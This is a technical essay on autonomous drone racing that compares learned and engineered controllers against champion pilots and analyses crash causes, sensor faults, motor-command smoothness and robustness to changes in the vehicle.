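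MAVLab, the Delft laboratory that later built MonoRace, won the final in Austin, Texas. Its drone completed the course in 12 seconds, which Fortune (2019) reported was 25 percent faster than the runner-up, the University of Zurich. The drone then raced Gabriel Kocher, the professional drone pilot who designed the Split-S track. It improved its time to 11 seconds, but Kocher finished in 6.

The winning drone averaged 6.8 m/s and peaked at 9.2 m/s. Its average speed and time imply a course of roughly 80 m, so Kocher must have averaged about 13 m/s, well above the drone's top speed. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two leading teams used neural networks to find the gates but followed planned paths. The drones that lost to Kocher therefore combined learned vision with hand-designed controllers.

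### Time trials with motion capture

In June 2022, three champion drone pilots came to a flight arena in Zurich to race an autonomous drone. Alex Vanover had won the Drone Racing League's world championship in 2019, Thomas Bitmatta had twice won the MultiGP International Open World Cup, and Marvin Schaepper had been Swiss champion three times. Song and colleagues gave them a week to practice on a track that Schaepper had designed, with loops, a hairpin and a vertical ladder of gates. The pilots could fly a drone identical to the autonomous one or bring their own with similar capabilities.

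The contest was a series of time trials. The learned policy set the best lap times, and its laps varied less than any pilot's. It also reacted with less delay, reached higher speeds, flew a shorter path and passed closer to the gate frames. Song and colleagues attribute the close passes partly to motion capture, which gave the policy the quadrotor's almost exact position. A pilot who sees only a video image has to leave more room.

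The time trials show that an autonomous drone with near-perfect position data can outfly some of the best pilots in the world. Learning may not be necessary for this, because the contouring controller of Romero and colleagues, using motion capture, had already beaten a professional pilot, though not one with these titles.

### Swift's races

Swift raced the same three champions in 2022 without motion capture. Its drone carried a tracking camera, an IMU and a computer, and weighed 870 g. The pilots' drones had the same shape and motors, with ballast in place of the computer and tracking camera. All the drones had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 4.1, about a third that of the drone that reached 12 g.

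A professional pilot designed the track, which had seven gates and a 75 m lap. After a week of practice, each human pilot raced against Swift, starting beside it from a podium, and the first to complete three laps won. A pilot who crashed could continue if the drone could still fly. If neither drone could finish, the one that had flown farther along the track won.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
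|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift's 15 wins in 25 races are only modest evidence that it was better than the pilots. If they had been evenly matched, Swift would still have won 15 or more races about one time in five.

The lap times are better evidence of Swift's advantage. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded more than 300 laps by each contestant over the week, including 483 by Swift, whose laps were faster on average and more consistent. The averages somewhat understate the pilots' speed, because the pilots chose on each lap whether to push for speed. But Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second faster than Vanover's best.

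The margin over a single lap was small, 0.16 s according to Kaufmann and colleagues. *On Your Own* recalculated the best laps from the published recordings, after filtering to deal with gaps in the data, and got 5.11 s for Swift and 5.19 s for the best pilot. It also found that the pilots reached a higher top speed, 21.5 m/s against 19.4 m/s. Swift won by flying a shorter line at a higher average speed.

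Swift gained part of its lead at the start, where it took off 120 ms before the pilots on average. That is about a quarter of the half-second gap between its best race time and theirs. It gained most of the rest in tight turns. In the split-S, the pilots were faster going in and coming out, but Swift turned more tightly and was faster overall.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that training with a value network lets a policy account for consequences further ahead, whereas pilots plan up to about one gate ahead. The pilots turned to face the next gate sooner than Swift did, probably because they are used to keeping it in view. Swift had learned to fly some maneuvers using inertial data and other visual features. These explanations fit the recorded flights, but the races did not test them.

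Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent's drone, four after colliding with a gate, and only two because it was slower. It had no information about its opponent, so it aimed for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to improve the chance of finishing.

### What the simulations credit

To find out which parts of Swift mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared it in simulation with a policy trained in a simple simulator, a policy trained with domain randomization, and an MPC following a time-optimal trajectory. They varied the accuracy of the state estimate and the realism of the aerodynamics.

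| Aerodynamics | Exact state | State with realistic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | All four completed the track | Only Swift completed a lap |
| Realistic | Only Swift completed a lap | Only Swift completed a lap |

With simple aerodynamics and an exact state, the MPC had the fastest lap. When either condition changed, all three alternatives to Swift failed to finish the lap, while Swift only slowed down slightly.

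The researchers acknowledge that this was not an equal test. Only Swift had trained with models of the real drone's estimation errors and aerodynamics, fitted to recorded flights. The researchers therefore gave every controller the same model of the estimation errors and repeated the test with simple aerodynamics. Every alternative then completed more of the track, but only Swift finished reliably. The conditions were still not quite equal, because only Swift took account of how uncertain the model's predictions were.

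Two of the three failed alternatives were also learned policies. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of real flight data, and of the way Swift used it, than for the value of reinforcement learning itself. One round of data was enough, since the lap time changed by only about 0.02 s when the researchers recorded the improved policy's flights and trained it again.

The failure of the learned alternatives is hard to reconcile with the results of Song and colleagues, who worked in the same laboratory. Their gate-progress policy handled realistic aerodynamics after training on a simple model, even without domain randomization. The reason for the difference is unclear. The Delft networks later showed that domain randomization can be enough for a learned policy to fly a real drone, so the failure of one randomized policy is weak evidence against the method.

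Kaufmann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no traditional method, even with motion capture, had matched the lap times of Swift or the champions. A year later, MPCC++ nearly matched a learned policy's lap time, which weakened that claim.

### Advantages on each side

Even with matched drones, Swift and the pilots did not race on equal terms.

| | Swift | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between sensing and acting | 40 ms | About 220 ms |
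| Inertial measurements | Yes | No |
| Camera images per second | 30 | 120 |
| Preparation on the track | About 50 s of recorded flight for the final training | One week of practice |
| After a crash | No training in recovery | Can often fly on |
| Response to the opponent | None | Can change pace or line |

At a racing speed of 20 m/s, the drone flies 3.6 m during the pilot's extra 180 ms of delay. The pilot therefore has to anticipate what will happen several meters further ahead, and takes longer to correct for a gust or a slightly wrong turn. Engineers could measure how much this matters by adding 180 ms of delay to the machine's commands.

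Inertial measurements also give Swift an advantage. Drone pilots can't feel the aircraft's accelerations as an onboard pilot would, so they have to judge them from the video. The pilots' faster camera partly offset this advantage by giving them a new image every 8 ms, compared with every 33 ms for Swift.

Before the races, the researchers used motion capture to measure the drone's true position during recorded flights and calculate the error in its onboard estimate at each point. Swift did not use motion capture for its estimates during the races. The researchers also fitted the aerodynamic model to flights on the race track, which they compared to the pilots' practice. The comparison is reasonable, although no pilot can practice as much as Swift did in simulation.

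The pilots' greatest advantage was robustness. They could hit something at full speed and continue if the drone still worked. Swift's training flights ended at the first collision, so it was never trained to recover from one. Pilots also coped with changes in lighting, whereas Swift's vision system relied on the track looking much as it had during training.

### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The Zurich researchers had chosen their own hardware and track, but three years later a Delft team won on equipment and a course that others had chosen. Heise's *Autonomous drone beats human drone world champion in race* also stresses this difference. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League (DCL) held the event on April 11 and 12, 2025, with a prize pool of $1 million.

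Each autonomous drone's only sensors were an ordinary IMU and one forward-facing camera with a rolling shutter, which records an image line by line and so distorts fast motion. The organizers supplied the drone and allowed no motion capture, even during practice. A run was two laps of an 11-gate track in a hall 100 m long and 30 m wide.

According to MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by another entrant, teams received maps of the track in advance but could not measure the built track precisely. MonoRace, the Delft system, works out its position by comparing the gates in the image with their known places in the layout, so Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* is wrong to state that it flew without a preloaded map. The human pilots also knew the venue, because they had flown their own tournament there on the same days.

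MonoRace won the time trial for autonomous drones. It then flew three heats against human champions in a knockout tournament for the best machines and pilots.

| Round | MonoRace | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterfinal | 17.18 s | Vicent, no time |
| Semifinal | 16.59 s | Killian Rousseau, no time |
| Final | No time | Yuki, no time |

The drone flew its fastest run in the semifinal. Bahnam and colleagues report a time of 16.56 s, based on the drone's own state estimate, while the time in the table comes from the organizers' radio timing.

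None of the three pilots recorded a time against MonoRace, so their speeds can only be compared with MonoRace's across different heats. Rousseau took 24.07 s in the quarterfinal and 19.71 s against the other losing semifinalist, who beat him in 19.14 s. Yuki took 23.06 s and 20.74 s on the way to the final. MonoRace's best run took 13 percent less time than the 19.14 s run.

That margin may overstate the machine's advantage. The two slowest of these times came in heats where the opponent, another team's autonomous drone, failed to finish, and a pilot whose opponent has crashed has no reason to hurry. On the other hand, Rousseau and Vicent may have crashed because they were taking risks to keep up with a faster drone. The results alone don't show whether either explanation is correct.

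The final is even harder to interpret, and it gives no evidence about speed because Bahnam and colleagues put an x in place of a time for both finalists. They do not explain how the organizers chose between them. The organizers declared MAVLab the winner, according to UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*. They may have ranked the drones by distance, as in Zurich, but this is a guess. Robin Ferede, a member of the MAVLab team, told ESA (2025) that "our drone crossed the finish line first" in the final tournament. This doesn't match the two missing times unless Ferede meant an earlier heat.

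Ferede said that the Delft team adjusted the network between runs during the tournament. They flew a network called M17 in the quarterfinal, then switched to the faster M16 for the semifinal and final. The team had to set the level of risk between heats, whereas a human pilot can adjust it during a race.

The paper on MonoRace appeared in *Science Robotics* on October 14, 2026, a year and a half after the race. The result is still the best evidence that a learned controller can beat champions outside its designers' own laboratory, with sensors similar to a pilot's. The controller had a clear lead in finishing times, but there were three heats, so the result is better evidence of its speed than of how often it would win.

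### A planned trajectory on the same drone

The Abu Dhabi event also allows a rough comparison of learned and engineered controllers, because the teams flew the same hardware. A team from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) came third in the time trial with a top speed of 43.2 km/h. MonoRace reached a little over 100 km/h.

KAIST's controller was entirely hand-designed. According to Azhari and colleagues, before the race a program computed a fast trajectory through the gates, which an MPC then followed, with a PID inner loop carrying out the MPC's commands. The planner gave up some speed to keep the gates in the camera's view. The team knew that reinforcement learning had outperformed optimal control in the laboratory but considered it very hard to deploy in the time available. They wanted a system they could get working quickly and improve after each flight.

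The controllers don't account for the whole difference in speed, because the two teams also estimated position differently. KAIST processed 30 images a second and MonoRace 90. KAIST's system tracked visual features and used the gates to correct the drift that builds up, and the team called this correction the foundation of its design. If the position estimate is uncertain, any controller has to fly more slowly to get through a gate 1.5 m wide.

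The drag race, on a straight 83 m course, supports the same conclusion. KAIST came second with a top speed of a little over 59 km/h, or 16.4 m/s. A drone accelerating at 1 g reaches that speed in about 14 m, and this one could accelerate much harder. Flying in a straight line requires little tracking ability, so something else probably limited the drone's speed, most likely sensing and deliberate caution.

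The comparison shows what each approach achieved under the same rules and deadline. But Delft had spent years developing networks of this kind, while KAIST had chosen methods it could develop quickly. A fairer test would run both controllers on the same drone with the same state estimator.

### Engineered controllers against pilots

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi has raced an engineered controller directly against a professional pilot. The system, described in *On Your Own*, is an MPC that follows a planned trajectory using a stereo tracking camera and an IMU. The researchers demonstrated it on two tracks, one with motion capture for checking the estimates and one with no external measurement at any time. On the second track, the team could not have tuned the system against true positions the way the Zurich researchers had.

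The system needed little preparation for this second track. The researchers labeled 80 images by hand and used them to adapt a large vision model, which then labeled the rest of the training images for the drone's gate detector. The pilots flew replicas of the autonomous drone, with lead-filled copies of its computer and camera to match its weight and balance.

The human pilot was faster than the machine in the researchers' own figures, although they describe the result as matching professional pilots. On the track without motion capture, the best human lap took 5.04 s and the machine's best took 5.60 s. The pilot reached 25.6 m/s and the machine 21.2 m/s, and the pilot won the head-to-head race.

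Much of this gap probably reflects the safety margin in the plan. The drone had a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 7 on a full battery, but the team planned its trajectory for a ratio of 3.8. By the rule that lap time varies as $(k^2-1)^{-1/4}$, a plan that used the full ratio would take

$$\left(\frac{3.8^2-1}{7^2-1}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.73$$

times as long. The pilot's lap took 0.90 times as long as the machine's, so the unused thrust was more than enough to cover the difference. The rule ignores drag and a sagging battery, and the MPC could not have followed a full-thrust plan safely. Still, the engineered system lost while flying well within the drone's limits. Swift had beaten its opponents by staying closer to those limits than they did.

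### Abu Dhabi, January 2026

At the league's second championship, in January 2026, the rules again limited autonomous drones to one forward-facing camera and an IMU. TII's team set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 s, and MAVLab came second with 12.832 s, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026). These times are not comparable with MonoRace's 16.56 s in 2025, which covered two laps. Without a pilot's time on the same track, they also don't show whether TII's drone was faster than the best human.

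TII's drone then met MinChan Kim of South Korea, a world champion, in a best-of-nine final, which Kim won by five heats to four. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes how he often let the drone take an early lead and flew clean lines behind it. He won heats this way when the drone crashed, while the drone won others with faster laps. In the deciding ninth heat, the drone hit a gate and could not recover.

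A score of 5–4 is the closest possible in a best-of-nine match, so it hardly shows which side was better. How the heats went is more informative. Kim could win without being faster, by finishing whenever the machine failed to. Against a consistent opponent, a fast machine's chance of winning depends mostly on how often it completes the course. Swift's eight losses to collisions had followed the same pattern.

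Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the TII team, said the main difference between the two sides was recovery. Kim also fell during the final but kept flying. Al Shehhi added that lighting the system was not trained for can affect the camera, and that air disturbed by a nearby drone can upset the sensors until the machine loses control. The other drone's air also caused Kim trouble, and in the last heat he stayed far enough back to avoid it. He also said that seeing the machine ahead of him made him nervous.

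The coverage of the final does not make clear what kind of controller TII flew. Al Shehhi co-wrote *On Your Own*, in which the drone used an MPC, but the team may have changed its method since. Her remark that "we train our models with disturbances" could refer to a learned controller or only to the networks that detect gates. Kim's win therefore can't be counted as evidence against learned controllers.

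## Crash records and robustness tests

Swift lost most often through collisions, half of them with the opponent's drone, which it could not detect. The other recorded failures have several causes, and some of the best documented began with sensor problems, before the policy made any error.

### A saturated accelerometer

MonoRace's accelerometer could measure up to 16 g. The drone's thrust reached only about 7 g, but frame vibration and sensor noise pushed the readings past the limit, mostly in the split-S and in a sharp, fast turn after the first gate of the second lap. The readings then became erratic, sometimes with extreme errors, instead of stopping at 16 g, which would have been easy to spot.

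The drone estimated its position from images of gates and from measured accelerations. An image gives a position directly, but only if the software finds enough of the gate's corners, which it did in 963 of 1,620 images on the fastest successful flight. Between images, a Kalman filter adds up the accelerations to update the velocity, and the velocities to update the position. If the acceleration reading is wrong by 5 g for a tenth of a second, the velocity estimate is off by about 5 m/s. The position estimate then drifts by half a meter, a third of the width of a gate opening, every tenth of a second until an image corrects it. Bahnam and colleagues report that accelerometer saturation almost inevitably led to a crash.

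Their repair uses the equations of the training simulator, which predict the acceleration from the motor speeds and the drone's velocity. The filter compares the prediction with the measurement, after smoothing both in the same way, and switches to the predicted acceleration on all three axes whenever

$$\|a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{IMU}}\| > 22\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The researchers also increased the filter's uncertainty about its position and attitude during these moments, so that images count for more. This probably matters a lot, because the filter rejects any camera position too far from its own estimate, and the distance it allows grows with its uncertainty. If the estimate were wrong but the uncertainty low, the filter could reject the measurements that would have corrected it.

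The network M17 crashed in two of four flights without the correction and in none of three with it. With so few flights, both crashes would have fallen among the four uncorrected ones about 29 percent of the time even if the correction had made no difference. The flight logs are better evidence. When the researchers ran the corrected filter on the recording of a crash in the split-S, it traced the drone's real path into the lower gate, while the original filter had lost track of the drone.

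The correction is only as accurate as the drone model, and the forces measured on M16's fastest lap differed substantially from the model's predictions. For a fraction of a second, a rough prediction is still much better than a broken reading. Over a longer period the prediction would drift too, and a damaged propeller would make it wrong just when it was needed.

Ferede and colleagues had reached the same 16 g limit in earlier flights with motion capture, and they responded by reducing the vibration. They compared three materials for mounting the flight controller and chose Moongel, a soft damping pad that blocked high-frequency shaking but still transmitted the drone's real motion. The pad makes saturation less frequent but cannot help once the sensor has saturated.

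### Corrupted images

The camera's long cable on the Abu Dhabi drone bent under high thrust and sometimes touched other components, including a storage drive whose electrical noise corrupted the images. In ten recorded flights, between 8 and 75 percent of each flight's images were corrupt, and two flights ended in crashes. In one, the camera failed completely in mid-air. In the other, 75 percent of the images were corrupt, and the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, got through one gate and hit the next.

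The drone also completed the full track with half of its images corrupt. Bahnam and colleagues credit three checks between the camera and the policy. The gate-detection network found no gates in the damaged parts of an image, a geometric test discarded corners that did not fit the expected gates, and the Kalman filter rejected positions too far from its estimate. An occasional good image was enough to correct the drift. A later hardware change removed the interference.

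The interference occurred mainly under high acceleration along the drone's vertical axis, which is also when the accelerometer saturated. The filter handles these two faults by relying on the camera when the accelerometer fails and on the accelerometer when the camera fails. One hard turn could make both fail together, though the researchers do not describe a flight where this happened.

Crashes also moved the camera, because its mount was flexible. An error of 2 degrees in the assumed camera angle shifts the estimated position of a gate 10 m away by about 35 cm. After a crash or repair, the team flew the track with one of its safer networks and then searched for the camera angles that made the predicted gates overlap best with the gates in the images. In a test on race data that started 2 degrees off on each axis, forty search steps raised the average overlap from 0.64 to 0.78 and brought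 the angles to within a degree of a separate calibration. The search runs between flights, so it doesn't help a drone that clips a gate and keeps flying.

### Policies that train on the true state

Whatever the fault, the policy receives a wrong position, velocity or attitude. MonoRace's policy trained on the exact state in simulation but received an estimate in flight. None of its 24 inputs indicated how uncertain that estimate was, so it could not respond to a poor estimate by slowing down or aiming for the middle of the gate. Bahnam and colleagues list this as one of the system's weaknesses.

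Swift's training included estimation errors modeled on recorded flights. This training would not have prepared the policy for a saturated accelerometer unless saturation had occurred on one of those flights. The method also needs motion capture, so the Delft team could not have used it in Abu Dhabi. Kaufmann and colleagues write that the errors depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors, so a new venue may need new recordings.

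Bahnam and colleagues suggest training one network to map images directly to motor commands. Such a network could in principle learn to fly more carefully when the view is bad. But it would also remove the separate state estimate, where the team installed the checks that saved several of its flights.

### Conditions missing from training

Kaufmann and colleagues propose training both the gate detector and the model of estimation errors in more varied conditions, so that Swift depends less on the track looking familiar.

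*Deep Drone Racing* (2019) describes a network trained on simulated images with random variation in lighting, viewpoint, background and gate appearance. It flew a real drone without further training, about as well as a network trained on real images, and the variation improved its flying in conditions that were not in its training data. Bahnam and colleagues trained MonoRace's detector on 3,500 synthetic images and 500 real ones, with random changes of color, brightness, noise and blur. A human pilot could fly through a round gate without difficulty, but their software is built to detect rectangular gates and would need a different method for round ones.

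The model of estimation errors is harder to vary. A computer can generate thousands of images of a dim hall, but someone has to fly a quadrotor in a real one and measure its true position to learn what errors the position estimate has there.

MonoRace was no better prepared than Swift to recover from a crash. Its simulated flights ended when the drone hit a gate or spun faster than 1,700 degrees per second, which is nearly five turns per second. Hwangbo and colleagues showed in 2017 that learned controllers can recover from difficult orientations if their training includes them, but they used motion capture to track their drone. After a collision in a race, the state estimate may be wrong and the camera may have moved. Adding tumbling drones to the simulator would help the policy learn to recover, but it would not fix those two problems.

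### Motor commands that switch too fast

The reward can also cause failures. If it measures only how far the drone is from its target, it doesn't penalize the policy for reversing its commands at every step, as the Pennsylvania policy trained on instantly responding motors seems to have done. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, using a problem with no physics or noise. The policy must bring a number to a target, and each action is added to the number, so the right action equals the remaining difference. The learned policies tended to push hard in one direction or the other instead, so the number overshot and oscillated around the target.

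The same group at Boston University had encountered the problem on drones. In *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Attitude Control* (2018), Koch, Mancuso and colleagues compared learned networks with PID in the inner loop, which controls rotation. Their simulator, GymFC, held the drone's center of mass in place, let the drone turn freely and penalized only errors in its rotation rates. The best networks were more accurate than PID, but the researchers tested them only in simulation.

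A year later, Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019), in *Neuroflight*, explained why such networks would not fly a real drone. They behave like a PID controller with its gains set too high, which never stops correcting. Each rapid change of speed draws a surge of current through the motor's windings. The windings heat up, their insulation can fail, and the motor burns out in a short circuit. The researchers therefore added a reward for keeping the commands steady,

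$$r_\Delta = \beta \sum_i \max\big(0,\; \Delta_{\max} - (\Delta y_i)^2\big)$$

where $\Delta y_i$ is the change in motor $i$'s command since the last step, $\Delta_{\max}$ sets how much change still earns something, and $\beta$ is a weight. The policy collects this reward only when its rotation error is already small, so it can still react sharply to a new command. In simulation, the average change in the commands fell by 88 percent.

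Training also rewarded low motor output, because a drone held in place can rotate correctly at any total thrust, but a free one would shoot upward if the thrust were too high. The resulting network replaced the PID loop and the mixer in a version of Betaflight. It ran more than 2,000 times a second on a microcontroller, and a drone using it flew rolls, flips and a split-S.

*How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) reports that Neuroflight's networks reached their target rotation rates faster than a tuned PID controller, both in simulation and in reality. But when Mysore and colleagues flew the best of these networks, it was no more accurate than PID and was rough on the motors, drawing almost three times the current. Only a handful of the networks trained this way were fit to fly.

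Mysore and colleagues stopped relying on the reward and put the penalty into the training of the policy itself. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximizes

$$J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|$$

where $J$ is the usual training objective, $\pi(s)$ is the policy's command in state $s$, and $\bar s_t$ is a copy of the current state with random noise added. The $\lambda_T$ term makes successive commands similar. The $\lambda_S$ term makes commands similar in nearby states, so that a small measurement error has a small effect. The table gives the results on a real drone. Roughness is the average frequency of the motor signals, weighted by amplitude, on the researchers' own scale.

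| Controller | Error in rotation rate | Current | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 deg/s | 8.07 A | 0.40 |
| Best Neuroflight network | 5.19 deg/s | 22.87 A | 4.3 |
| Successive commands only | 7.82 deg/s | 7.59 A | 1.10 |
| Nearby states only | 14.85 deg/s | 4.59 A | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.28 deg/s | 4.86 A | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79 percent less current than Neuroflight and 40 percent less than PID. It also trained the most reliably, since all ten of its networks could fly. But its error was almost twice that of PID, a level the researchers considered acceptable for flight.

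The middle rows show why the method needs both terms. A network trained only to keep successive commands similar was very smooth in simulation, at 0.056, but about twenty times rougher in flight. It had learned to be smooth along the states the simulator produced, but noise and unmodeled effects put a real drone in other states. Training only for similar commands in nearby states avoided most of that roughness but made tracking poor.

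Engineers often filter the output of a classical controller, and Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a trained network in their one-number problem. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the network lose control completely. The network had trained on a system that responded at once, so it overcompensated for the filter's delay. On the drone, training with the filter in place also failed.

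How much smoothness to require is still a matter of judgment. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that CAPS can suppress changes in action that the task needs. In two tests that required precise action sequences, CAPS averaged rewards of −18.6 and −20.7. A variant that targets zigzags and is more tolerant of steady changes averaged −14.3 and −14.2.

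Racing makes this conflict worse, because the fastest maneuvers need abrupt commands. The penalty that Bahnam and colleagues added after MonoRace's motors overheated leaves moderate changes free:

$$p = \lambda \sum_i \max\big(|u_i[k]-u_i[k-1]| - d,\; 0\big)$$

$u_i$ is a motor command between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the change allowed per step without penalty. M17 used an allowance of 0.3 and a weight of 0.005. If all four motors jumped across their full range in one step, the penalty was 0.014, while flying toward a gate at 20 m/s added 0.2 to the reward per step. The penalty mildly discouraged pointless switching, but was small enough that a policy could still switch sharply when a turn required it. The team had first tried penalizing low motor commands, which worked less well.

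### Vehicles that differ from the simulated one

A drone also changes after training. Its battery drains, its propellers chip, and its owner may attach a payload or move the software to another frame. The usual protection is domain randomization, which varies the drone's parameters during training. Ferede and colleagues tested it in simulation for the two racing drones at Delft. The 3-inch drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the 5-inch one and less than half the control over pitch. Networks trained for one drone crashed the other in at least 99.8 percent of runs, even when training had varied every parameter by 30 percent. The general network, whose training ranges included both drones, crashed in 5.4 percent of runs on the smaller one and 1.2 percent on the larger.

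How much speed the general network lost depended on the drone. On the real 3-inch drone, the general network passed 31 gates in 12 seconds, while a network trained on that drone with 10 percent variation passed 38 or 39. On the 5-inch drone, the general network was slower but passed almost as many gates.

A policy without memory has to be cautious enough for the weakest drone it trained on. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) tries to avoid this limitation with a policy that has memory. The policy can infer what kind of drone it is flying by comparing its recent commands with the motion that followed.

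To train such a policy, they generated 1,000 random quadrotors in simulation and trained a separate teacher network for each. A single student network then learned to imitate all the teachers without receiving any drone's physical parameters. The student has only 2,084 weights and carries 16 numbers from each step to the next. The student wasn't trained to estimate these parameters, but a linear formula applied to those 16 numbers predicts the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The full training took about 36 hours on a laptop.

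The student flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining. On a figure eight lasting 5.5 seconds, its average error was 0.20 m. On the Crazyflie, its error was 0.19 m, only slightly worse than the 0.17 m of a policy trained only for that drone. The student also kept control with a mixture of two-blade and three-blade propellers, although it had trained only with four identical ones. It hovered with 1.2 kg of water bottles attached and flew in wind gusting to 10 m/s. When someone hit the drone from below and tilted it past 90 degrees, it lost height but recovered.

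In the Delft experiments, by contrast, even giving the network the drone's true parameters did not clearly help, so a shortage of information can't be the whole explanation. Training one network on many vehicles at once may be the harder part. Eschmann and colleagues avoided this by training each teacher on only one drone. Their task was also gentler than racing. The drones reached 3 to 4 m/s indoors, and one reached 10 m/s outdoors. It is still unknown whether memory would recover the speed lost to randomization in a race.

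The student policy made some of the drones bob slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues could reproduce this in simulation by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The policy seems to estimate a drone's thrust from how the velocity changes after each command, so a late reading makes the estimate wrong. The policy had trained on thrust-to-weight ratios of up to 5, and on a simulated drone with a ratio of 12 it stayed in control but flew at the wrong height. When the researchers limited that drone's thrust to a ratio of 5, it tracked very well.

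Ren and colleagues went further and retrained the policy during the flight. They start with a simple model of the drone. A small network learns the difference between the motion this model predicts and the motion measured in flight, and the policy then trains on the corrected model, starting from the drone's current state. A third component sets the pace by minimizing

$$\lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha + \lambda_{\text{safe}}\sum_k \Psi(E_k - E_{\text{th}})$$

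where $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the time allowed for the path, $E_k$ is the predicted tracking error and $E_{\text{th}}$ is the largest error the operator accepts. The function $\Psi$ is close to zero below that limit and rises steadily above it. The drone therefore speeds up while it tracks well and slows down when it does not.

The researchers tested this on a 192 g drone by adding a 60 g payload, clipping its propeller tips, and doing both. Each change caused large tracking errors at first, but a single update removed most of them. The drone then sped up again, to a lower limit than the intact drone's. On an inspection route with a fan blowing across it, ten updates cut the time from 12 to 7 seconds. In simulated wind of 5 m/s, the drone reached 6.8 m/s, while a version without the learned correction stayed at 4.7 m/s.

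An update takes about nine seconds on a powerful computer on the ground, longer than one of Swift's laps. The drone has to keep flying with the old policy until the update arrives, so the method can adapt to slow changes such as wear, or to a sudden change that doesn't crash the drone first. RAPTOR's policy adapts within milliseconds, but only in ways it learned beforehand.

Retraining in flight also makes the state estimate more important. Ren and colleagues used motion capture and assumed that the estimate was accurate and prompt. Their correction network learns from estimated states, so it could learn a sensor fault as if it were a change in the drone, and the policy would adapt to a change that had not happened.

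### Deliberately altered inputs

These faults were accidental, but researchers can also alter a policy's inputs on purpose to find the smallest error that makes it fail. Random noise is a weak test. For a small change $\delta$ in the inputs, a command changes by about $\nabla\pi(s)\cdot\delta$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient. With $n$ inputs on similar scales, a change in a random direction typically has only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that effect, or about one fifth for MonoRace's 24 inputs. A policy that tolerates random errors of a certain size may therefore fail under a chosen error one fifth as large. A chosen error can also push the drone the same way at every step, whereas random errors partly cancel.

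The CAPS smoothness term for nearby states is one defense, because it makes the policy's actions differ less between those states. Mysore and colleagues mention a similar method that Shen and colleagues developed at about the same time. It made policies more robust to noise and improved their rewards. Both methods reduce the policy's sensitivity at the states sampled in training, but neither guarantees a limit on it. Computing the exact limit for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks.

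Tests that feed false inputs to drone policies have mostly imitated particular faults rather than searching for the worst possible error. They suggest that a policy is most vulnerable to errors in the inputs that help it most, such as battery voltage for Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' policy and velocity for RAPTOR's. Eschmann and colleagues propose adding more noise to the velocity during training and also giving the policy accelerometer readings, so that it depends less on a single source.

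MonoRace's filter applies the same idea before the policy receives any input, checking the accelerometer against a model and the camera against the filter's own estimate. It is the only one of these defenses with a record in real crashes, but the team designed it for faults that produce wild readings. A steady false acceleration of 20 m/s² would stay under the 22 m/s² threshold and still add an error of 2 m/s to the velocity estimate within a tenth of a second.

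## Collisions with other drones, which the reward left out

Some crashes happen even though the sensors, the state estimate and the motors are all working. Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the opponent's drone. In Abu Dhabi in 2025, MonoRace flew in an event where four autonomous drones raced together. It took off first, caught up with the slower drones to lap them and flew into one, which left it in third place. Bahnam and colleagues explain that MonoRace could not detect other drones.

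Both policies did what their training had rewarded, which was to make progress through the gates. The opponent was missing from the reward, the policies' inputs and the simulator. More accurate control would not have helped, because the drone would still have followed the same line into the other drone.

The reward also helps explain why Swift did not slow down when it was ahead. The reward for a meter of progress is the same whether the drone leads by two seconds or trails.

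Racing only two drones partly hides the problem of collisions between them. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) points out that Swift led from start to finish in every race it completed, and a drone in front is unlikely to hit one behind it. That protection disappears when a fast drone laps a slow one, or when four drones reach the first gate together.

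MAVLab, the team behind MonoRace, won the multi-drone title at the next championship in January 2026, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). The win alone doesn't show that its drone had learned to avoid other drones, since a fast drone can also win by staying ahead of them.

### Rewarding the win

One remedy is to put an opponent in the simulator and reward the policy for beating it. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* trained two policies against each other. A policy earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it from behind and 50 for completing a lap first. The penalties for crashes and contact were a few points or less, and the reward had no term for gate progress or distance from the opponent. Each policy observed the other drone's position and velocity.

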